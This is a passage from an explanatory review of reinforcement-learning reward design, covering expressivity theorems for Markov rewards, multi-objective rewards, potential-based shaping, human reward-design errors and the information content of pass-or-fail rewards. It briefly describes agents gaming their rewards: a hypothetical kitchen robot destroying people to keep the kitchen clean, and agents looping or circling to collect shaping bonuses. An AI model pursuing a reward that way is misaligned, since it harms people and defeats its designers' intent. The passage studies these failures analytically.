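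Grounded rewards don't resolve LeCun's complaint that reward carries too little information, and they may make the problem worse. A teacher can rate a Spanish lesson in a minute, but the exam may be months away and still produces only one mark. AlphaProof avoids this difficulty because a computer can check a formal proof.

### The kitchen robot that removes the mess

Silver and colleagues also describe a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, and say it would have to understand utensils, predict future mess from conversations and encourage young children to make less of it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could instead keep the kitchen clean forever by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a person has to add constraints in advance, because nobody can let a robot learn not to kill by trial and error.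 Someone also has to recheck the constraints if the family later gets a new pet, such as a parakeet.

A robot that emptied the house would still need to see, move and plan, so the example doesn't refute the claim that reward leads to intelligence. But an agent might not learn every ability on the list, since this robot wouldn't need to be tactful with children. More importantly, a reward that is enough to produce an intelligent agent can still be far from enough to make it behave as its designers wanted.

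Glukhov compares the hypothesis to behaviourism, which explained behaviour through past rewards and punishments, and to the economists' model of people as always maximising their wealth. He thinks all three stretch a useful idea too far. He also claims that reward can improve an existing solution but can't lead an agent to a real invention. AlphaZero's new openings are evidence against that claim, at least in board games.

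His argument about trade-offs is harder to dismiss. Suppose an animal sends the same signal to its brain through $N$ separate channels. More channels mean fewer errors, but each one costs energy. The net benefit is proportional to

$$R(N) = -\alpha f^N - \beta N$$

where $f$ is roughly the chance of an error in one channel, $\alpha$ is the price of an error and $\beta$ is the price of a channel. With $f = 0.1$, the best number of channels is two if an error costs 100 times as much as a channel, and four if it costs 10,000 times as much. Glukhov points out that there is no unique, objective way to put both prices in the same units. For the squirrel, Silver and colleagues could answer that errors and channels both cost food, so hunger supplies the unit. A designer who has to weigh a passenger's safety against a late arrival has no such unit and must choose one.

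### A task that no Markov reward can express

The reward hypothesis, not to be confused with the similarly named reward-is-enough hypothesis, is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote both *Reward is enough* and *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, proposed it in 2004.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested it with a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is an agent that maximises whatever reward she writes. The researchers allow her only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on anything earlier. They consider three ways in which Alice might define her task:

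- She divides all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
- She ranks the policies, with ties allowed, for example as great, good and terrible.
- She ranks trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This lets her ask Bob to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or else a subgoal in under 20.

A reward expresses the task if the expected returns from the starting state match Alice's division or ranking. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

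One of their examples has two states and two actions, and it is easy to turn into a laundry problem. A robot receives a shirt, then a towel, then a shirt, and so on, and drops each item into the left or the right basket. Alice wants the shirts and towels kept apart, but she doesn't care which basket holds which. The robot's state is just the item in its hand. Alice therefore has four rewards to choose: $a$ for a shirt on the left, $b$ for a shirt on the right, $c$ for a towel on the left and $d$ for a towel on the right. Leaving out a factor that all four policies share, the returns are:

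| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Shirts left, towels right | $a + \gamma d$ | Yes |
| Shirts right, towels left | $b + \gamma c$ | Yes |
| Everything left | $a + \gamma c$ | No |
| Everything right | $b + \gamma d$ | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to $a + b + \gamma(c + d)$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable returns were higher than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be larger. So no choice of the four numbers works.

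Alice can easily fix this in two ways. She can pick one of the acceptable policies and reward the robot only for putting shirts on the left and towels on the right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for any single deterministic policy that ignores the past, some Markov reward makes it optimal. Or she can add the last basket used to the robot's state and reward the robot for switching baskets each time. The failure therefore comes less from reward being one number than from what information the reward function receives.

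Skalse and Abate argue that a reward must rank imperfect policies correctly as well as identify the best one, because training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy and the agent usually ends up with an imperfect one.

### An algorithm for finding the reward

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a task defined by acceptable policies, it calculates how often each of those policies would visit each state, with later visits counting for less. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. A policy's return is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these visit frequencies, so each of Alice's requirements becomes a linear equation or inequality. The algorithm chooses rewards so that all the acceptable policies have the same return, which exceeds the other policies' returns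 by as large a margin as possible. If the largest possible margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task in that form.

Computers can solve such problems quickly if the rewards can take any value. If Alice may use only a fixed, finite set of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. The algorithm also needs a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. Even an environment with 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, so for a real robot, specifying the task this way could be harder than writing a reward.

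The researchers ran the algorithm on 200 random tasks for each setting, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks were impossible to express. The proportion of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, as one would expect from the laundry example.

They also tried a designed reward in the eleven-square grid described earlier, where the square that gives −1 is a fire. They chose two very cautious policies as acceptable and compared the reward the algorithm produced with the usual one. An agent quickly learned one of the cautious policies from the designed reward. With the usual reward, it learned a policy close to them but not quite the same. The comparison was unfair, since the designed reward already contained a lot of knowledge about the right behaviour.

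A further theorem shows that a task can be expressible as a reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will act in before she writes his reward.

### When one number is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify exactly which goals a reward can express. They describe a goal as preferences between histories, meaning everything an agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory, and the fifth is new.

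| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent. | Treating justice and mercy as impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change your preference. | Going as fast as possible under a limit on average risk |
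| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | Refusing any chance of a crash, however small, to save time |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can weaken a preference between two futures, or erase it, but can't reverse it. | Keeping shirts and towels apart in either basket |

The first four axioms guarantee a utility, $u$, for every history. A designer could then define the reward at each step as the change in utility, but that reward might depend on everything that had happened before. With the fifth axiom, utility takes the form

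$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is one step, $h$ is the history that follows it, and $t \cdot h$ is the two together. The reward $r(t)$ and the discount $\gamma(t)$ depend only on that step. The discount lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step. The laundry task doesn't fit this equation. A towel is better on the opposite side from the shirt before it, so changing the shirt's side reverses which side is better for the towel, and no discount between 0 and 1 can produce that reversal.

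The rewards in this theorem are unique only up to scale, so doubling them all leaves the goal unchanged. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) conclude that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function produces.

Designers may break the independence axiom without noticing. Suppose a taxi should go as fast as possible while its average risk stays at 2 or below. Route A has a speed of 5 and a risk of 2, and route B has a speed of 9 and a risk of 4. A is better, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi takes the chosen route or a third one with a speed of 1 and no risk. Choosing A then gives an average speed of 3 and an average risk of 1, while choosing B gives an average speed of 5 and an average risk of 2. B is now better, because it is faster and stays within the limit. Bowling and colleagues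 give a similar example. Giving the reward function a memory wouldn't help, because no utility for individual trips can produce both preferences.

This isn't obviously a fault in reward. A passenger on route B faces the same danger however the coin might have landed, and a limit on average risk lets the taxi make up for dangerous trips with slow ones. A designer who objects to dangerous trips can give each one a large penalty.

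Continuity raises a similar issue. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that without it, some goals need a reward made of two or more numbers in order of priority, where the second number matters only if the first is tied. A taxi that put safety first in this sense would accept any delay for the tiniest reduction in risk. Exact ties in risk are rare, so its speed would hardly ever matter. Most people who say that safety comes first probably don't mean this.

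Completeness is the axiom with the strongest case against it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis limits us to encoding goals without incomparable or incommensurable values, and many philosophers think some human values are of that kind. But an agent still has to act when such values conflict, and training it on one number settles the conflict in advance.

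### Several goals at once

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote *Scalar reward is not enough* as a direct response to Silver and colleagues. They agree that an agent can acquire knowledge and learn to imitate by maximising one number. But they argue that most real tasks involve several conflicting objectives, and that an agent should receive a separate reward for each. Silver and colleagues had already said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

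A weighted sum can miss reasonable compromises. Suppose one driving policy scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for each. With weights that add to 1, the third policy always totals 4, while the better of the other two totals at least 5. So no choice of weights selects the third policy, even though it is the only one acceptable on both counts. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a goal depends on the average totals of several rewards, a single Markov reward can match it only when the goal amounts to a fixed weighting of those rewards.

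In this example, using each extreme policy on half of the trips gives an average of 5 for both safety and speed, so the compromise is worse if only averages matter. If every trip matters, the designer can make the reward at the end of each trip equal to the lower of its two scores. The compromise then gets 4 and the extremes get 0. This reward is a single number but not a weighted sum, and calculating it requires information from the whole trip. The reply from Silver and colleagues therefore understates what one number can do, but it also leaves out how much history the reward function may need.

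The same applies to their claim that rewards can represent an aversion to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it will choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can't express this preference unless the state includes the earlier result.

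Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, and that the value of food depends on how hungry the animal is. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) answers that a fixed function can combine many drives into one number, and that the state can include the animal's hunger. It finds a more serious problem in goals that set a minimum, such as getting enough water on average. Such goals can break independence in the same way as the taxi's limit on risk.

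Separate rewards have another advantage, independent of these theorems, because they let an agent identify whether it lost points for safety or for speed. An agent that receives only a total can't do this, just as the metal press in the earlier example couldn't identify which piston was wrong. Separate rewards also let an agent adapt quickly if its user's priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues add that people can check such an agent more easily, because it can report which trade-off it made. They find the pebble collector alarming for the same reason that others worry about an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

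The same limits apply to LeCun's cost, which is also a weighted sum that comes out as one number, so they are no reason to prefer his design to an ordinary reward. If his safety guardrails are terms in that sum, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them. If they are absolute, the agent has the same priorities as the taxi that would give up any amount of time for a tiny reduction in risk.

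## The case that a reward should be designed for its learner

LeCun disagrees with Silver and colleagues about a lot, but both treat the number an agent tries to improve as a statement of what the agent should achieve. Bratman, Singh and colleagues take a third position in *Strong Mitigation*, where they distinguish the reward a designer uses to evaluate an agent from the reward the designer builds into the agent to guide it. Similarly, a piano teacher who wants a pupil to play well at a concert may spend months praising a steady rhythm. The praise is good if it leads to a good concert, and it may become useless once the pupil has improved. On this view, the built-in reward is a teaching device, so we can judge it only together with its learner.

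### Choosing the reward whose learner does best

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took the idea from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but reproduction is too rare and too late to teach an animal where to find water. Animals have hunger, thirst and pain instead, which turn a distant pressure into an immediate one. A designer could search for rewards in the same way. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the best reward for an agent $A$ as

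$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

$R_A$ is the set of rewards the agent could use, and $P$ gives the probability of each environment $E$ it might be placed in. The history $h$ is everything that happens while the agent learns from the reward $r$ in that environment, and $F$ is the designer's measure of success, called fitness. To solve the problem by brute force, a computer gives a candidate reward to a new agent, runs the agent for a full lifetime in an environment drawn from $P$, and scores the resulting history with $F$. It repeats this many times for every candidate and keeps the reward with the highest average score.

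The formula includes the agent, so a different learner may need a different reward. If the candidate rewards include a direct translation of the designer's measure, the best candidate can't do worse on average than that translation. The limits that Abel and colleagues proved for Markov rewards apply to the reward the agent receives but not to the designer's measure, which can be any function of the whole history.

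### The hungry and thirsty agent

In one simulation, Singh and colleagues put an agent in a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their places change from one life to the next. The agent's fitness rises by 1 for each step it is not hungry, and it gets hungry again one step after eating. Water adds nothing to its fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

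The agent used Q-learning, a model-free method that learns a score for each action in each state. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward subtracts 0.04 per step when a hungry agent is also thirsty, although thirst is not part of the designer's measure. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst included some penalty for it. Fitness depended heavily on the size of the penalty and peaked at 0.04. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it then spent too little time eating.

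The most obvious reward, a positive number for eating and zero for everything else, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect that this was because the learner's scores for actions start close to zero. If every hungry step brings a small negative reward, the actions the learner has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores. A reward that is never negative doesn't have this effect. The effect doesn't depend on food or water, and a learner with another way of exploring might not need negative rewards.

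In a second simulation, food came in boxes that stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward made hunger less unpleasant while a box was half open. The agent therefore learned to find and open boxes while they were still empty, and it could eat efficiently as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best reward based only on eating had to learn this after the food appeared.

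### Why a limited agent can do better with a different goal

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that these gains come from the agent's limits. They tested a simulated bird that hunts worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

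In one version, the bird can plan as far ahead as needed, but it can't see a worm until reaching it and doesn't remember where it has looked. The researchers added a bonus for actions the bird hadn't recently taken in the same place, then searched for the best balance between this bonus and the reward for eating.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Limited bird, rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
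| Bird that moves at random | 6.0 |
| Limited bird, best reward found | 74.5 |
| Bird that keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

The limited bird did far worse than chance when its reward was the designer's own goal. It probably kept returning to where it had once found a worm, but no new worm could appear there until it had eaten one elsewhere. The best reward weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating.

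The researchers also varied how far ahead the bird could plan when it could see the worm. A bird that didn't plan at all moved randomly, so no reward could help it. With eight steps of planning, the bird could always find a path to the worm, and the simple reward for eating was already the best one. Between these extremes, the designed reward helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never benefit from a reward that differed from the designer's goal.

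Improving the agent sometimes works better than improving its reward. In the hidden-worm task, the bird with a memory ate 50% more worms than the bird with the best reward. But a better agent may require too many resources, or nobody may know how to build one. When Sorg and colleagues trained an agent to swing up a two-jointed pendulum, they often gained more by rewarding the height of the tip than by changing how finely the agent divided up the pendulum's possible positions.

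If the conjecture is right, a reward that compensates for a weakness can become a distraction once the weakness is gone. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method for improving the reward during the agent's life, whereas the terms of LeCun's intrinsic cost are fixed. Some designed rewards do carry over to new places, though. One reward, tuned for a grid with a strong fan, led a bird to avoid areas that its world model predicted badly. It worked just as well in a grid with a dark room, where the bird earned over six times as much as it did with the plain reward for eating.

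### Guidance that leaves the goal alone

A designer who adds guidance to a reward can change the goal by accident. Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor of five squares, the rightmost square is the exit, and each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. The best policy is to walk straight to the exit, for a return of −4. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right. The agent can now step right and then left for a net reward of 1 and repeat this indefinitely, so its best policy is never to leave.

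Designers have made this mistake in practice. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of an agent that learned to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of guidance that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

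$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. (The letter $F$ now stands for the bonus, and not for fitness.) To see why it is safe, add up the discounted bonuses along a path. The first is $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second counts for $\gamma$ times as much, so it contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and its last term cancels the first term of the bonus before it. The same happens at every step, which leaves

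$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the path ends in a state with a potential of zero, the term with $s_T$ is zero. If the path goes on forever, the term approaches zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

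In the corridor, the designer can set the potential to −3 times the number of steps to the exit, so that it runs from −12 at the start to 0 at the exit. A step to the right still earns a bonus of 3, but a step to the left now brings a penalty of 3.

| Path | Original return | With the naive bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the exit | −4 | 8 | 8 |
| One step back on the way | −6 | 9 | 6 |
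| Ten steps back on the way | −24 | 18 | −12 |

The shaped return is always 12 more than the original. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Klassen points out that the ideal potential for a state is its value under the best policy. In the corridor, this is minus the number of steps to the exit. A step to the right then gives $-1 + 1 = 0$ and a step to the left gives $-1 - 1 = -2$, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward will walk straight out. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the designer has to guess them, for instance from the distance to the goal.

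Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its initial scores. The bonuses therefore give the agent a rough critic in advance. They can make learning much faster, but they can't help an agent whose limits prevent it from following the original best policy however long it learns. For example, the bird that couldn't remember where it had looked needed a reason to keep exploring forever. Sorg and colleagues see this as the difference between their approach and shaping, which aims to reach the same final behaviour sooner.

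### What goes wrong when people design rewards

Most designers choose rewards by trial and error, rather than by systematic search or from a theorem. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then watched 30 people, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, design rewards for an hour each. The task was a smaller version of the hungry-thirsty problem, with lives of 200 steps. Participants chose the four rewards, the learning algorithm and its settings, and tried to train an agent that was hungry as little as possible.

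Fifty-three per cent of the final rewards failed to express the task, meaning that in at least one arrangement of food and water, the best policy under that reward scored differently from the best policy under the designer's measure. Most of these rewards failed only when the food and water were in opposite corners rather than neighbouring ones. Participants could have avoided the problem by giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, because every algorithm on offer could learn from that, but 97 per cent added guidance.

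Booth and colleagues trace the failures mainly to one misunderstanding. In their comments, 83 per cent of participants rated how good it was to be in each state. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Each rating sounds reasonable, but an agent adds up its rewards. It could get 0.3 on almost every step by standing at the water and drinking, while a trip to the food risked a long walk back at −1 per step, so the best policy was to drink forever.

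The researchers also tested how much a reward's success depends on its learner. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well Q-learning agents did with them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. One reward worked very well with one neural-network algorithm, but a second algorithm learned essentially nothing from it. Of the 22 participants whose rewards the researchers could compare, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm.

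Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, and warn that it makes comparisons between algorithms unfair when the reward is tailored to one of them. Singh and colleagues would expect the same result, since they define the best reward relative to an agent. A designer who wants one robot to work may be happy to tailor its reward, but will have to start again after changing the learner. Tailoring isn't always necessary. When Booth and colleagues tested 107 of the participants' rewards on four algorithms, the designer's own measure was the best reward for two of the algorithms.

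Better feedback seems to help. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon lander. An expert had compared pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. All the participants could check whether their reward gave the expert's pick a higher return, and six also saw a score for overall agreement with the expert. If there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs that the reward ranks the same way as the expert, minus the share it ranks the opposite way.

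Agents trained on the rewards of those six landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants still changed the weights 44 times on average with the score, compared with 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained a reward function directly on the expert's choices, so that nobody has to set the weights by hand.

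### Rewards that machines learn or write

Developers already train language models with rewards learned from comparisons. They collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly.

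In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a language model slowly. This happens when it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce, because the policy gradient is then close to zero. They measure this by the variance of the scores across those answers. The minimum training time for a given improvement grows in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't really solve the problem, because developers usually rescale them anyway.

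Razin and colleagues proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with a very inaccurate one. They also proved that the best reward model for training one language model may work poorly for another, because it gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the second model is likely to produce. The proofs cover only a simplified kind of policy, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. In some cases, training on a learned reward model gave better results than training on the true reward. This is good evidence for treating reward as a teaching device, because even the designer's exact goal was not always the best thing to train on. Still, an inaccurate reward model can quickly train a language model to do the wrong thing.

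Language models can also write the reward as a program. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, describe an earlier system called Eureka, in which a language model writes many rewards, a computer trains an agent on each, and an evolutionary search builds on the best. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) reports that a GPT-4 system of this kind wrote rewards that outperformed human-designed ones on most complex tasks, and that it taught an agent to spin a pen, which manual reward design had failed to do. *RF-Agent* (2026) replaces the evolutionary search with a tree search that makes better use of earlier attempts, but it still has to train a new agent for each reward it tests.

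These searches are close to the original optimal reward problem, except that a language model proposes the candidate rewards. They still need an outer measure to serve as $F$. This measure can be much cruder than a reward, because the search uses it only to compare trained agents and it doesn't have to guide an untrained one. Silver and Sutton's proposal is similar, with the user's satisfaction as the outer measure. But a search selects whatever scores well, so any mistake in the outer measure affects the choice of reward. Eureka requires a numerical measure of success, and Ma and colleagues note that this may be no easier to write than the reward itself.

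They tried to do without one in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. Their instruction was to win races "while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards, and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model, which could also process video, compared the agents in pairs to choose the best. A person then watched that agent and wrote comments for the next round. The second model agreed with human judges on 74 per cent of pairs, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other (79 per cent).

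With the person's comments, all ten runs of the search produced an agent that stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track. Three of these agents also finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a superhuman agent trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long time. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three runs produced an agent that stayed within the limits. The experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so a newer model might well give better comments. But the researchers still needed a standard of sportsmanship to test the result, and they took their limits from GT Sophy, whose reward people had written by hand.

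## How many bits a reward carries, and why a few can go far

LeCun's figure of a few bits per sample was a rough estimate. Researchers who train language models can count the bits more exactly, because many of them use a reward with only two values. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers a mathematics problem or writes a piece of code, a computer checks the result, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of text.

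By these counts, a reward carries even less information than LeCun suggested. Yet such rewards have made language models much better at mathematics and programming, largely because of what the models had already learned from text.

### The ceiling on a pass-or-fail reward

Suppose an engineer uses a policy gradient method to train a model on 1,000 attempts, each marked pass or fail, and then loses the trained model. If she still has the original model, the problems, the training program and the random numbers it used, she needs only the list of 1,000 passes and fails to rebuild it. The original model will write the same first attempt again, and she can look up its reward, make the same update, and repeat the process for the remaining attempts. Everything the model learned from its rewards therefore fits into 1,000 bits.

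If passes are rare, she can compress the list. At a pass rate of $p$, the average number of bits per attempt is at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more formal version of the argument. Each policy gradient update multiplies the direction that would make the attempt more likely by a single number, the reward minus a baseline. The direction depends only on the model and what it wrote, so all the new information about the reward function comes from that number, even when the update changes billions of parameters.

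Now suppose the model sees the right answer instead, and the answer is one token long. If the model had given that token a probability of $p$, seeing it conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the two kinds of feedback:

| Pass rate | Pass-or-fail reward (bits, at most) | Revealed one-token answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

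The bottom row describes an untrained model that guesses at random among 100,000 tokens. The revealed answer carries about 92,000 times as much information as the reward for a single guess. The model could still find the answer by guessing, but this would take about 100,000 attempts. The rewards from those attempts would together carry about 18 bits, roughly as much information as the revealed answer.

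Patel argues that low pass rates matter more than the table suggests. Raising the pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computing as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A model that started from nothing would therefore spend most of its training where rewards carry almost no information. Its updates would also be very noisy, since most batches of attempts would contain no passes and a rare pass would cause a sudden jump. Self-play avoids this problem. For example, AlphaZero always faced an opponent about as good as itself, so it won about half its decisive games.

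On average, the revealed answer carries at least as much information as the reward, because a model that sees the right answer can always work out whether its own guess would have passed. Above a pass rate of one half, the reward has the higher figure, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. At a pass rate of 0.9, the reward's 0.47 bits is an average over passes and fails, while the revealed answer's 0.15 bits covers only the case where the model's favourite answer is right.

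### Bits per token

Language models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each reward takes a lot of computing to obtain. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much information a model receives per token. In pretraining, each token carries at most about 16 bits, and about 3 once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail. That is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, compared with about 30,000 bits in pretraining. For tasks that take a skilled person more than an hour, Ord guessed that a model might write a million tokens, which gives less than one bit per million.

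Ord concluded that the shift towards reinforcement learning had cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He cautioned that this compares upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than the limit from either kind of training. He also noted that a reward for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more valuable than others. Knowing whether you solved the task is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board seldom is.

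### Small adapters

If rewards carry so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes each of the model's original weight matrices $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and training changes only $B$ and $A$, which together form the adapter. The rank is the number of columns in $B$, which is also the number of rows in $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter for it contains only 8,192.

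In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the whole run could provide at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, and earlier work had found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter should have room for about 6 million bits. By the same calculation, the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, could provide at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a small adapter could reproduce that result too.

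The rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full training on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In a larger experiment with a different model, adapters of various sizes progressed almost identically to full training, and both methods produced models that learned to backtrack and check their work. In supervised training, by contrast, the small adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. One would expect this difference if examples contain much more information to store than rewards do.

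The figure of 320,000 bits is probably still too high. *sft v rl* (2025), an online article of short proofs, considers problems with a single right answer. If 32 attempts produce 32 different answers, either one of them is right or none is, so there are only 33 possible outcomes. The 32 rewards together carry at most $\log_2 33$, or about 5 bits. By this count, the rewards carried at most about 50,000 bits in the MATH run and at most about 1.4 million in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

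The storage figure has held up well. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise random sequences, which a model can predict only by storing them. The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter on a small model. Rank-1 adapters on larger models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter and were still improving when training stopped.

The match with full training is less dependable. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), some high-rank adapters collapsed abruptly during reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the difference from the earlier results to a combination of batch size, length of training, learning-rate schedule and other settings. A high-rank adapter can store more than a low-rank one, so a lack of storage can't explain these collapses. Training may fail to find a solution even when the model has room for it.

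### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the adapter far smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the main directions along which each of the model's weight matrices acts. It combines these directions using fixed random matrices, so training adjusts only how much of each random matrix to use, and many layers can share these amounts. The smallest adapters have a single trainable number, and an adapter with 13 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 26 bytes.

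The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters, on the 7,500 problems in GSM8K. They made three passes through the problems with four attempts at each, for a total of 90,000 rewards. They also trained adapters of the same sizes by supervised learning on written solutions:

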